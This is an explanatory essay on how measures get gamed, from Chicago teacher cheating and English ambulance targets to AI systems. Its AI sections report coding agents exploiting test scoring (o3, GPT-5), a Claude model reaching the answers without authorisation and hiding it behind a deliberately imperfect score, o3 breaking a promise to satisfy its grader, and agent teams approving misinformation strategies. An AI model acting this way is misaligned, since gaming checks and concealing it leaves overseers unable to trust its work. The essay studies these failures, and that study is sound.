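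Audits can make a measure harder to game. If the teacher has a 40% chance of catching dishonest work and cancelling the points it added, the average gain from an hour of cheating or copying falls from 5 points to 3, and with equal weights the student goes back to studying. Any chance above 20% would be enough.

The theorem assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity raises each mark and that the student responds perfectly rationally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to cases where people know only part of the rule and where features affect one another. It also finds computational obstacles to designing suitable rules, even when people have complete information.

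### What several measures can fix

Adding a measure can also protect something that the existing ones leave out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of the missing subjects reduces the pressure to cut them. Human judgement can be a measure too. Programmers who rate each other's work can notice code that is quick but sloppy, though ratings take time and reward flattery.

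In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky similarly recommend using several metrics together, bringing in outside auditors, considering people's own accounts alongside the numbers, and involving the people the system affects most.

All this helps less when the measures share a weakness. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't prevent gaming if they can cheat on all the tests. In the classroom example, suppose the student can buy a set of answers that covers both the test and the homework, and each hour spent on this raises both marks by 3. An hour of studying raises both by only 2, so no choice of weights will make studying the better option.

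Averaging several measures also fails to remove honest errors that the measures share. Suppose a health service picks out the clinics that score highest with a single inspector, and half of their lead over the average is luck. If it instead averages the scores of four inspectors whose errors are independent, 80% of the lead is real. But if half of the variance in each inspector's error comes from a shared source, such as faulty patient records, only 62% is real, and adding more inspectors can never raise this above 67%.

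Developers of language models have tried to reduce gaming with ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same reply. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that over-optimisation fell sharply when they used the lowest score in the group or penalised disagreement between the models. A reply that one model overrates then gains little unless the others overrate it too.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded more cautiously the same year that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in later training. If the people who supplied the ratings all preferred long answers, every model trained on those ratings may learn to overrate length, and even the lowest of the models'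 scores for a long answer will be too high. Before adding another measure, a designer should therefore ask whether the easiest trick against the existing ones would also work on the new one.

### Updating the measure as conditions change

A designer can keep changing what the measure includes instead of measuring everything at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising an incomplete proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, and they also show when updating the proxy prevents this. The designer calculates each feature's "sensitivity", which is the value of a small increase in the feature divided by the resources that increase uses. The proxy should include the features that currently have the highest sensitivities.

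In the recommendation website example, the goal is the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and wellbeing. Each feature uses attention in proportion to its square, so a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is highest for the scarcest features. At the start, revenue and engagement are at 1 and have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and wellbeing are at 7 and have a sensitivity of 0.07. A proxy that includes only revenue and engagement is therefore a good choice at first. When all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the total is at its highest. The designers keep the whole gain if they stop there, and if they overshoot, they can switch the proxy to diversity and wellbeing.

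Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of updating guarantees improvement under three conditions:

- The algorithm must be efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from the omitted features goes into the proxy. If it could destroy wellbeing for almost no extra revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.
- The algorithm must work slowly compared with the checks. If improvement is certain only within half a unit of the present state, and the site moves by up to a tenth of a unit a day, the designers have to check at least every five days.
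- The features in the proxy must have strictly higher sensitivities than those outside it, so the guarantee runs out when they draw level. This may happen before the system reaches the best state.

They can guarantee the best state by also requiring the algorithm to leave every omitted feature unchanged while it works, though they acknowledge that this is hard to do in practice.

The designers also have to see the whole state of the system at every check, including the parts the proxy omits. They can't know that wellbeing has fallen from 7 to 5 unless someone measures it, and they left it out of the proxy because it was extremely hard to measure.

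Choosing what to include in a measure takes less data than optimising the measure. For example, surveying a thousand of a site's users every three months might show that wellbeing has become the most urgent problem, even though it would provide too little data for an algorithm to rank millions of posts. The site would have to change slowly enough for the surveys to keep up.

### The proxy treadmill

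Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also leaves out people who study each new measure and find a way round it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) recounts how French officials in Hanoi offered a bounty for dead rats in 1902. The number of corpses soared, but there seemed to be as many rats underground as ever. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials began paying for tails instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

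John and colleagues think the same process operates in markets, schools, evolution and even the brain. Whenever a system selects or rewards people, animals or behaviour by an imperfect proxy, pressure builds for the proxy to diverge from the goal. If the regulator responds by tightening the standard, the result can be a "proxy treadmill", in which new tricks and new requirements keep prompting each other. They expect this to produce instability, inflation, and increasingly elaborate measures and responses. In grade inflation, for example, universities ask for higher grades once more pupils have top ones, which gives schools a reason to raise grades again.

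The Hanoi case is weaker evidence for the treadmill than it appears, because officials changed the bounty to get rid of the corpses, not to stop gaming. The new version was easier to game, since a catcher could take the tail and release the rat, and an hour of pre-gaming might have revealed this. Some revisions also happen before people have learned to game the current measure. If pupils need six months to work out how to beat an exam, replacing it once a year leaves it open to gaming half the time, while replacing it every three months doesn't give them long enough to learn.

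Pernu (2024) challenges the idea of failure itself in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, one of some twenty commentaries published with John and colleagues' article. Pernu argues that proxy failure is a feature of every adaptive system, and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, if every pupil's mark rises by ten points, the marks exaggerate what pupils know but still rank them correctly. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant can do algebra will think the grades have failed, while a university that only needs to choose the best applicants may be satisfied.

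This is a good reason not to count every turn of the treadmill as a failure, and John and colleagues accept that some proxies remain informative during inflation. It is less convincing about Hanoi, where officials wanted fewer rats and ended up with more, because a designer who has stated the goal has already decided which view matters.

John and colleagues also argue that proxies drift less when the regulator is itself under pressure. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong things may lose money and have to change. Many public bodies don't face this pressure, so a bad measure can last for years unless an outsider can show that it has stopped working.

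## Checking whether a measure is being gamed

Outsiders rarely see anyone gaming a measure, but gaming often leaves traces in the data. Investigators look for four signs:

- **Bunching:** results pile up just on the rewarded side of a threshold, with too few just beyond it.
- **Improbable records:** the data contain patterns that honest work would almost never produce.
- **A gap between measures:** the rewarded measure improves, but an independent measure of the same thing does not.
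- **A fall on a fresh test:** scores drop when someone repeats the test with new questions or closer supervision.

To use any of these signs, an investigator has to estimate what the data would look like without gaming. If that estimate is wrong, honest people will look guilty or gaming will go unnoticed.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

About 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took a standardised test each spring. Poor results could put a school on probation or send a pupil to summer school. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

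The two economists looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. Pupils keep much of what they learn, but they don't keep answers that a teacher filled in for them. The economists also looked for improbable answers. From each pupil's past scores and background, they estimated how likely the pupil was to choose each answer to each question. They then calculated four indicators for every class:

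- how unlikely its most unusual block of identical answers was
- how closely the pupils' answers matched overall
- how much this matching varied from question to question
- how often pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Among the roughly 90% of classes with the least suspicious answers, score jumps followed by falls were about equally common at every level of suspicion. Their frequency rose sharply among the most suspicious classes, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating.

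In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, let Jacob and Levitt test the method. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the original test, using a different version and guarding the answer sheets closely. The table gives the average changes in reading scores, except for the random group, whose figure combines reading and maths. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

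| Type of class | Classes | Gain over the year | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | +28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | +16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | +26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | +20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | +14.5 | −2.3 |

The last two groups were there to test other explanations. Pupils may not have tried as hard on a retest that didn't count, but then the random classes should have fallen as far as the suspicious ones. Unusually high scores also tend to fall on a retest because they are partly luck, but the classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains. The contrast was weaker in maths, where the most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and the classes with large gains and ordinary answers lost 3.3.

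The retests also showed which indicators were most useful. Allowing for the other indicators, classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than other classes. Identical blocks of answers predicted an extra loss of only 3 or 4 points, though they look more suspicious. Jacob and Levitt concluded that they had been wrong to give all four indicators equal weight.

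Even a good screening method can flag many innocent people when cheating is rare. Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in about 200 of almost 7,000 classes a year. If a method caught 160 of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest classes, or 136, nearly half of the flagged classes would be honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to retest a class, but not enough to punish its teacher. Chicago officials used the retests to choose 29 classes for further investigation, which included checking the answer sheets for erasures.

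A retest can't detect every kind of gaming. If a teacher spends the year drilling pupils on the kinds of question on the exam, the pupils will also do well on another version of it. A different test of reading is needed to check whether they have learned to read better. Jacob and Levitt cite evidence that much of the gain under high-stakes testing does not carry over to other tests of what are apparently the same skills.

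### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. From 2002 this was a key target in the "star ratings" that the government published for each service. A service that reached fewer than 65% got no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job. Bevan and Hood (*What's Measured Is What Matters*, 2006) call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning, in which managers also reported false figures.

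Without manipulation, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. At some ambulance services, it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, explain how the health inspectorate tested these drops. Its analysts fitted a line to the number of calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, extended the line over the next minute, and compared the prediction with the number the service had recorded.

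Suppose a service records 60 calls in the first ten seconds after the seven-minute mark, then 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 in the following ten-second intervals. If the decline continued, there would be 258 calls between eight and nine minutes. If the service recorded only 120, staff may have entered many of the missing 138 as faster than they were. The estimate is rough because any calls that staff moved to just under eight minutes also distort the trend.

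The inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" response times in this way. At another service, the recorded times clustered at every whole minute because staff had entered many of them by hand and rounded to the nearest minute, which was bad record-keeping but not gaming.

The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Three of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 did by 2004–05. Wales and Scotland adopted the same target without star ratings, and both were still reaching fewer than 60% of the calls it covered in time. Much of the English improvement was therefore probably real, though it was narrow. The ratings did not cover response times for less urgent calls, and only one service reached 75% of those within eight minutes in any of the five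 years.

Looking for spikes reveals only some kinds of manipulation. Each ambulance service decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the target, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Services also disagreed about when to start the clock. The first vehicle to arrive stopped it, even if that was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, one in four patients who needed hospital treatment therefore had a hidden wait for a vehicle that could take them.

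Detecting gaming did not always stop it. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders, yet auditors later found that its control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

### Hospital waits and real improvement

Bevan and Hood compared the official A&E figures with surveys of patients. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77% of patients said that they had. Patients may misremember, or count from a different moment, so gaming may not explain the whole gap. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits were getting shorter. The British Medical Association's surveys found that many hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Patients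 may really have spent less than four hours in A&E during that period, but the figures would be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

A&E times also bunched at four hours, though less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. Bunching alone can't show whether staff changed the records or hurried to treat people before the deadline. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that managers risked dismissal if their hospitals did badly on the target, so they had a reason to do either.

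*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses the bunching to estimate how the policy changed care. The policy shortened affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and mortality fell by 14%. According to a VoxEU article about the research, the evidence on why mortality fell is not causal, but it points to shorter waits rather than the extra treatment. The target therefore distorted medical decisions but still appears to have saved lives.

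Targets for planned operations also had some real effect. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime. The proportion of patients with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland, in both published and unpublished data. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits, which the policy did not focus on, fell too. This suggests that hospitals did not reduce long waits by making other patients wait longer.

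A later study by Marques and others, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), looked at the time before patients joined the official list. Between 2006 and 2009, official waits fell drastically, but patients' total wait in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had first spent longer in a "work-up" period. An independent measure therefore has to cover patients' whole wait, including the time before the official clock starts.

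According to an LSE summary of Bevan's research, targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure important aspects of performance and are hard to manipulate. Its examples are hospital waits and ambulance response times, which it contrasts with policing, where targets can make performance worse. Ambulance services had many ways to alter their figures, so it is too generous to describe the eight-minute target as hard to manipulate. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a target can be gamed and still do some good.

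### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

Gaming is easier to check for in AI agents, because researchers can run the same task hundreds of times and read everything the agent did. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring, instead of solving the problem, in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks and about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR thinks the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times, so it does not seem to have cheated because it misunderstood the task.

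*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming problems and alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate directly measures cheating and nobody has to judge each run. On one set of problems from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so it measures a model's behavior under particular conditions, not a fixed tendency. Hiding the tests from the agents almost eliminated cheating. AI monitors that read the agents' work caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65% on the larger software projects.

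Newer models have not consistently cheated less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a METR evaluation from June 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that year, cheated least in Gray Swan's test. These results don't establish a trend, because the two organisations used different tasks and a detected rate also depends on how well the evaluator detects cheating.

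Looking for implausibly good scores can miss cheating. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account. This happened even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. A model can be aware of a grader without cheating, so these signs alone don't show that it cheated.

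### Selective testing on a public leaderboard

A developer can also inflate a score by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks language models by asking people to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

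The best of many noisy scores is usually too high because the top scorer is usually lucky, as with the top-scoring clinic in a health service. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will typically be about 20 points too high. The researchers showed that the noise was real by submitting two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies' scores differed by 17 points.

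The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received about 30%. Developers can train on these data to suit the voters' tastes. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related automated test.

The Arena's operators replied that every developer could submit several versions, that the paper contained factual errors, and that the automated test was not the same as the human vote. They also pointed out that people keep voting on a model after its release. Enough new votes will mostly correct a lucky score. If a score that is 20 points too high rests on 3,000 private votes and the model then receives 27,000 new ones, the error in the combined score falls to about 2 points. But the new votes come too late to correct the ranking on launch day. And because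 they come from the same kind of voter, they can't be used to tell whether a developer has trained a model to please Arena voters at the expense of other users.

### Whether a model sides with its grader

Many checks can't distinguish a model that pursues what its users intend from one that pursues its grader's approval, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore put users' intentions in conflict with what the grader rewards. They couldn't just describe the conflict in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently, as some cars cut emissions only under test conditions.

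Instead, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones. The documents for the other reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them)

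If the first copy uses double quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preferences would have a negative gap. The researchers needed both sets of preferences because, in early trials with only one, models treated it as everyone's preference, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a model was acting to satisfy the grader or the users.

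The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

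Højmark and colleagues found with this method that o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on, as described earlier. They compared four versions of the model from before any safety training on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's lead over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law grew, while the gaps between those three changed much less. The growth was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

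In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
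| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before training on any of the documents, so the large change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that the late version's honesty had come to depend on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

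These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, using versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. The extra training may have changed the models in other ways. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might be indifferent to its grader or might have failed to recall the documents during the task. The method may also stop working if future models recognise that someone has altered their beliefs.

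### What a check can miss

Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, officials can't tell which of four things has happened:

1. Everything is going well.
2. Performance has become unacceptably poor in areas that nobody measures.
3. Staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
4. The figures are false.

Spikes and improbable records mainly reveal false figures and offer little help when nobody measures the goal itself. The eight-minute target, for example, was meant to save the lives of people with heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also recording how often patients' circulation returns after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this figure did not, officials would have reason to ask how services had achieved the faster times. The same problem arises with AI. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes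 that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Harm can also come long after the measure improves. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The waiting-time figures could have been accurate and still not shown this harm. It came to light because staff had filled in incident forms for all patients, but the forms could record harm only after it had happened.

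When an independent measure gets worse, gaming is only one possible cause. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its reward rose steadily while its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Every case name extracted from its citations passed a check for plausible formatting.

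Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. The model gave a properly formatted answer 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, though this is based on only about 35 questions. It may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. But the researchers had limited the length of its replies and asked for the answer at the end, so its longer replies may have been cut off before reaching it. Both explanations involve gaming the reward for length, but they call for different remedies. Sahoo and Shenk suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. If the answers reappeared, that would show the model can still give them.

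## Spreading decisions among many parties

Designing a measure, rewarding performance on it and checking it all depend on someone setting the measure for everyone else. A designer who can't write a complete objective could instead divide the decisions among many parties. But people call several different arrangements "decentralised", and most of them leave the same gaps in the objective.

### Many machines, many deciders, many objectives

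A system can run on many machines, give decisions to many people, or let those people pursue different aims. Suppose a health service uses the scheduling program that optimizes only for the four-hour target. Copying the program onto a hundred computers protects it against a fire in one building, but every copy still fails to account for what happens after the fourth hour. Letting each hospital's managers do the scheduling adds their knowledge of staff and wards. But if the service judges them all by the four-hour target, they have the same reason to neglect a patient who has already waited five hours.

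Only parties with different objectives can make up for what the formula leaves out. If patients can choose their hospital, someone who cares most about pain relief can choose on that basis, even though no formula includes it. Nobody has to fix every trade-off in advance either, because the rule that combines people's choices settles them, whether it counts votes, as in an election, or money, as in a market.

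Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021) warn in *Decentralisation* that distributing machines often fails to distribute power. The internet has no single central node, yet Amazon, Facebook and Google have built highly centralised services on top of it.

### Prices that reproduce the best plan

Hayek argued that prices let people act on local knowledge without reporting it to a planner. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, reviews a theorem, going back to Kantorovich, about when profit-seeking parties would carry out the best plan. McAllester imagines an economy in which machines do all the production and management. The net output of each good i is

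x_i = Endow_i + Σ_k z_k × (Out_k,i − In_k,i)

where Endow_i is the natural supply, z_k is how fast production process k runs, and Out and In are what the process makes and uses at unit speed. The objective is to maximise what consumers receive, weighted by market prices. Goods that production uses up entirely, such as engines that all go into cars, have no consumer price. The theorem concerns plans that no small change would improve. A plan has this property if and only if someone can give each of these internal goods a shadow price at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

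In Kantorovich's problem, a workshop makes sheets and shirts, with robots now doing the work. If both sell for £3, the best plan is still 40 of each, and the shadow prices are £1 a metre of cloth and £1 an hour of labour. A sheet (two metres, one hour) and a shirt (one metre, two hours) each cost £3 and break even. A towel that takes one metre and one hour would cost £2. Nobody will make towels if they sell for £1.50, but somebody will if they sell for £2.50, and then the original plan was not the best. Three towels bring in £7.50, while the same cloth and hours would make one sheet and one shirt, worth £6. The towel maker can work out whether towels are worth making without knowing anything about sheets or shirts.

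The result depends on several conditions:

- Inputs and outputs must rise in proportion, which excludes fixed costs. McAllester expects real processes to be nonlinear.
- The test considers only small changes, so a plan can pass it and still be worse than a very different plan.
- Consumer prices change as production changes, so someone has to keep measuring them.
- The theorem describes the best plan but not how to reach it. At the right prices, a sheet maker breaks even on 40 sheets or 60, so the prices alone don't tell it how many to make.

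A planner could also announce these prices, as Lange's board would have done, so the theorem isn't an argument for markets over planning. The theorem also takes the economy's objective as given and divides it among the parties. McAllester compares purchases to votes, acknowledges that rich people have more of them, and sets fairness aside. If dye from the shirts poisons a river that nobody has listed as a good, every process can break even while the fish die. Shadow prices reduce how much each party needs to know, but they don't add features that the objective omits or settle whose wants should count for more.

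### Trading without a central price

Economics textbooks often picture an auctioneer who finds prices that balance supply and demand for every good before anyone trades. Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, argues that the computation would take too long for this to be plausible. In Axtell's alternative, people trade in small, temporary groups. If they trade in pairs, many pairs can trade at once, and the number of trades needed grows in proportion to the number of traders and the square of the number of goods.

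The drawback of this speed is that the same good sells for different amounts in different places and trading redistributes wealth, so how well people do can depend on whom they happen to meet. Trading stops when nobody can gain without someone else losing, and the outcome at that point can be very unequal.

Ghosal and Porter point out that Axtell assumes the bargaining groups are well informed. Willing traders may also fail to trade. In the model in *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025), a sale happens only if both sides propose compatible trades. A baker and a farmer would both gain from exchanging bread for eggs, but if neither is offering anything, neither has a reason to go first.

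### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

Fernández Salguero compared planning with markets in a simulated economy of 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner estimated demand with an error of about 3%, calculated what each sector had to produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms and prices adjusted over ten rounds. A "meta-market" version had smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A separate program scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, so lower scores are better. It used 25 sets of weights.

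| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in the main test | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 held back for checking | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 added later | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner beat the meta-market under every set of weights. An algorithm searched for shocks, such as cyberattacks and corruption, that would reverse this result. It found none, but it tried only 18 steps in each of five cases.

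Fernández Salguero's own review explains much of the planner's lead. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy without a firm, and no firm could move into them. It also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the shock. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the market 78%. But the program required the planner to supply at least 94% of essential demand wherever capacity allowed, and gave the market no rationing or public reserves. The comparison therefore shows only how a rule about essentials performs against one particular market, which is too narrow a test to show what planning can do.

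Another experiment tested whether people would gain by exaggerating their needs by 15 to 140%. They lost on average, because an audit penalised reports that differed too much from an independent signal. But everyone exaggerated at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether one person could gain by lying while the rest were honest.

Despite the paper's title, none of the systems was polycentric, which would require several partly independent centres to share authority. Fernández Salguero suggests adding interacting regional planners, councils, firms and households, matching the model to real economic data, and making every system use the same production methods. Researchers could also test each rule separately, for instance by giving the market emergency reserves, which would be more useful to a designer than another comparison of two whole systems.

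### Competition for a proxy

Parties that decide for themselves still need a goal, which is often a proxy such as profit. Dividing an organisation can even create externalities. Suppose a paper mill saves £100 by dumping waste that costs a fishery £150. A company that owns both will stop the dumping, but if it sells the fishery, the mill has a reason to start again unless the fishery's new owner pays it to stop or the government intervenes.

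Competition can make the parties pursue the proxy harder. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, simulates 100 agents who might be scientists competing for jobs. Each chooses an amount of effort e, and has a way of working, θ, that determines how much of the effort serves the proxy and how much serves the goal:

proxy = e × cos(θ)

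goal = e × cos(γ − θ)

The angle γ measures how far the proxy and the goal diverge. Suppose it is 45°. An agent who works purely for the proxy (θ = 0°) with an effort of 10 scores 10 on the proxy and contributes 7.1 to the goal. An agent who works purely for the goal (θ = 45°) needs an effort of 14.1 to match that proxy score, and contributes 14.1 to the goal. The burden of effort rises with its square, so the second agent bears twice the burden to stay in the competition.

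In each round, a fixed share of agents falls below the cut-off and may be replaced by newcomers, who copy the winners' methods with small random changes. The population drifts towards the proxy even if nobody decides to game it, and stronger competition speeds up the drift.

Competition also makes agents work harder and removes less talented ones. When agents had no personal commitment to the goal, they contributed most to it after 100 rounds if about 60% fell below the cut-off each round. At higher shares, many gave up. With some commitment, the drift stopped before everyone worked purely for the proxy. Its extent depended mainly on the quality of the proxy and the strength of the commitment, while competition affected its speed. After 10,000 rounds, agents contributed most when only about 20% fell below the cut-off.

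These percentages are features of the simulation, not advice for a university. When Braganza simplified how agents value winning and how the model selects them, moderate competition no longer brought out the most effort, but stronger competition still sped up the drift. An earlier version, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), likens competitive pressure to optimisation pressure in machine learning. By that comparison, replacing one manager with many rivals can increase the pressure on a bad measure.

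### Teams of AI agents

Parties that share a goal can still lose sight of part of it when they divide the work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents using the same model. Ten tasks involved giving business advice in situations drawn from cases where US agencies had penalised companies. The other two involved writing software, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

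Teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the business advice, ethics meant following Anthropic's published principles. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation and missing fewer cases of sepsis. When people rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing which came from teams, the teams averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about 22% of the gap.

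The transcripts suggest why. Manager agents split each job into parts, and an agent that only had to project revenue didn't consider whether the plan was lawful or fair. When some agents raised concerns, others stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

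The gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on news. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results show that dividing work can weaken ethical limits, but not whether it does so in current teams. The agents also shared one goal, so the experiment did not test teams whose members have different objectives.

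### Quadratic funding

Mechanism design offers a way to combine different people's objectives without writing a common one. In quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, propose for projects that benefit many people, donors choose what to support and a sponsor adds matching money. A project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. If one person gives £100 to a park, the park receives £100 and no match. If 100 people give £1 each, it receives £10,000, of which the sponsor pays £9,900.

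The formula corrects people's tendency to ignore the benefit to their neighbours. Without a match, residents stop giving once another £1 spent on the park is worth less than £1 to them personally. With 100 equal donors and the match, an extra penny from one of them adds about £1 to the park's funding. They therefore keep giving until another £1 for the park is worth only a penny to each of them, or £1 to all of them together, after which more spending is no longer worthwhile. Buterin and colleagues show that, under standard economic assumptions, this produces the best level of funding.

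But the formula counts accounts, and the number of accounts is a proxy for the number of people. A donor can pretend to be several people, which is called a Sybil attack. The table shows what happens when one donor splits £100 equally between identities.

| Identities | Each gives | Match | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| 2 | £50 | £100 | £200 |
| 4 | £25 | £300 | £400 |
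| 100 | £1 | £9,900 | £10,000 |

Every extra identity adds another £100. If the donor owns the project, a fake identity would have to cost more than £100 to make the trick unprofitable.

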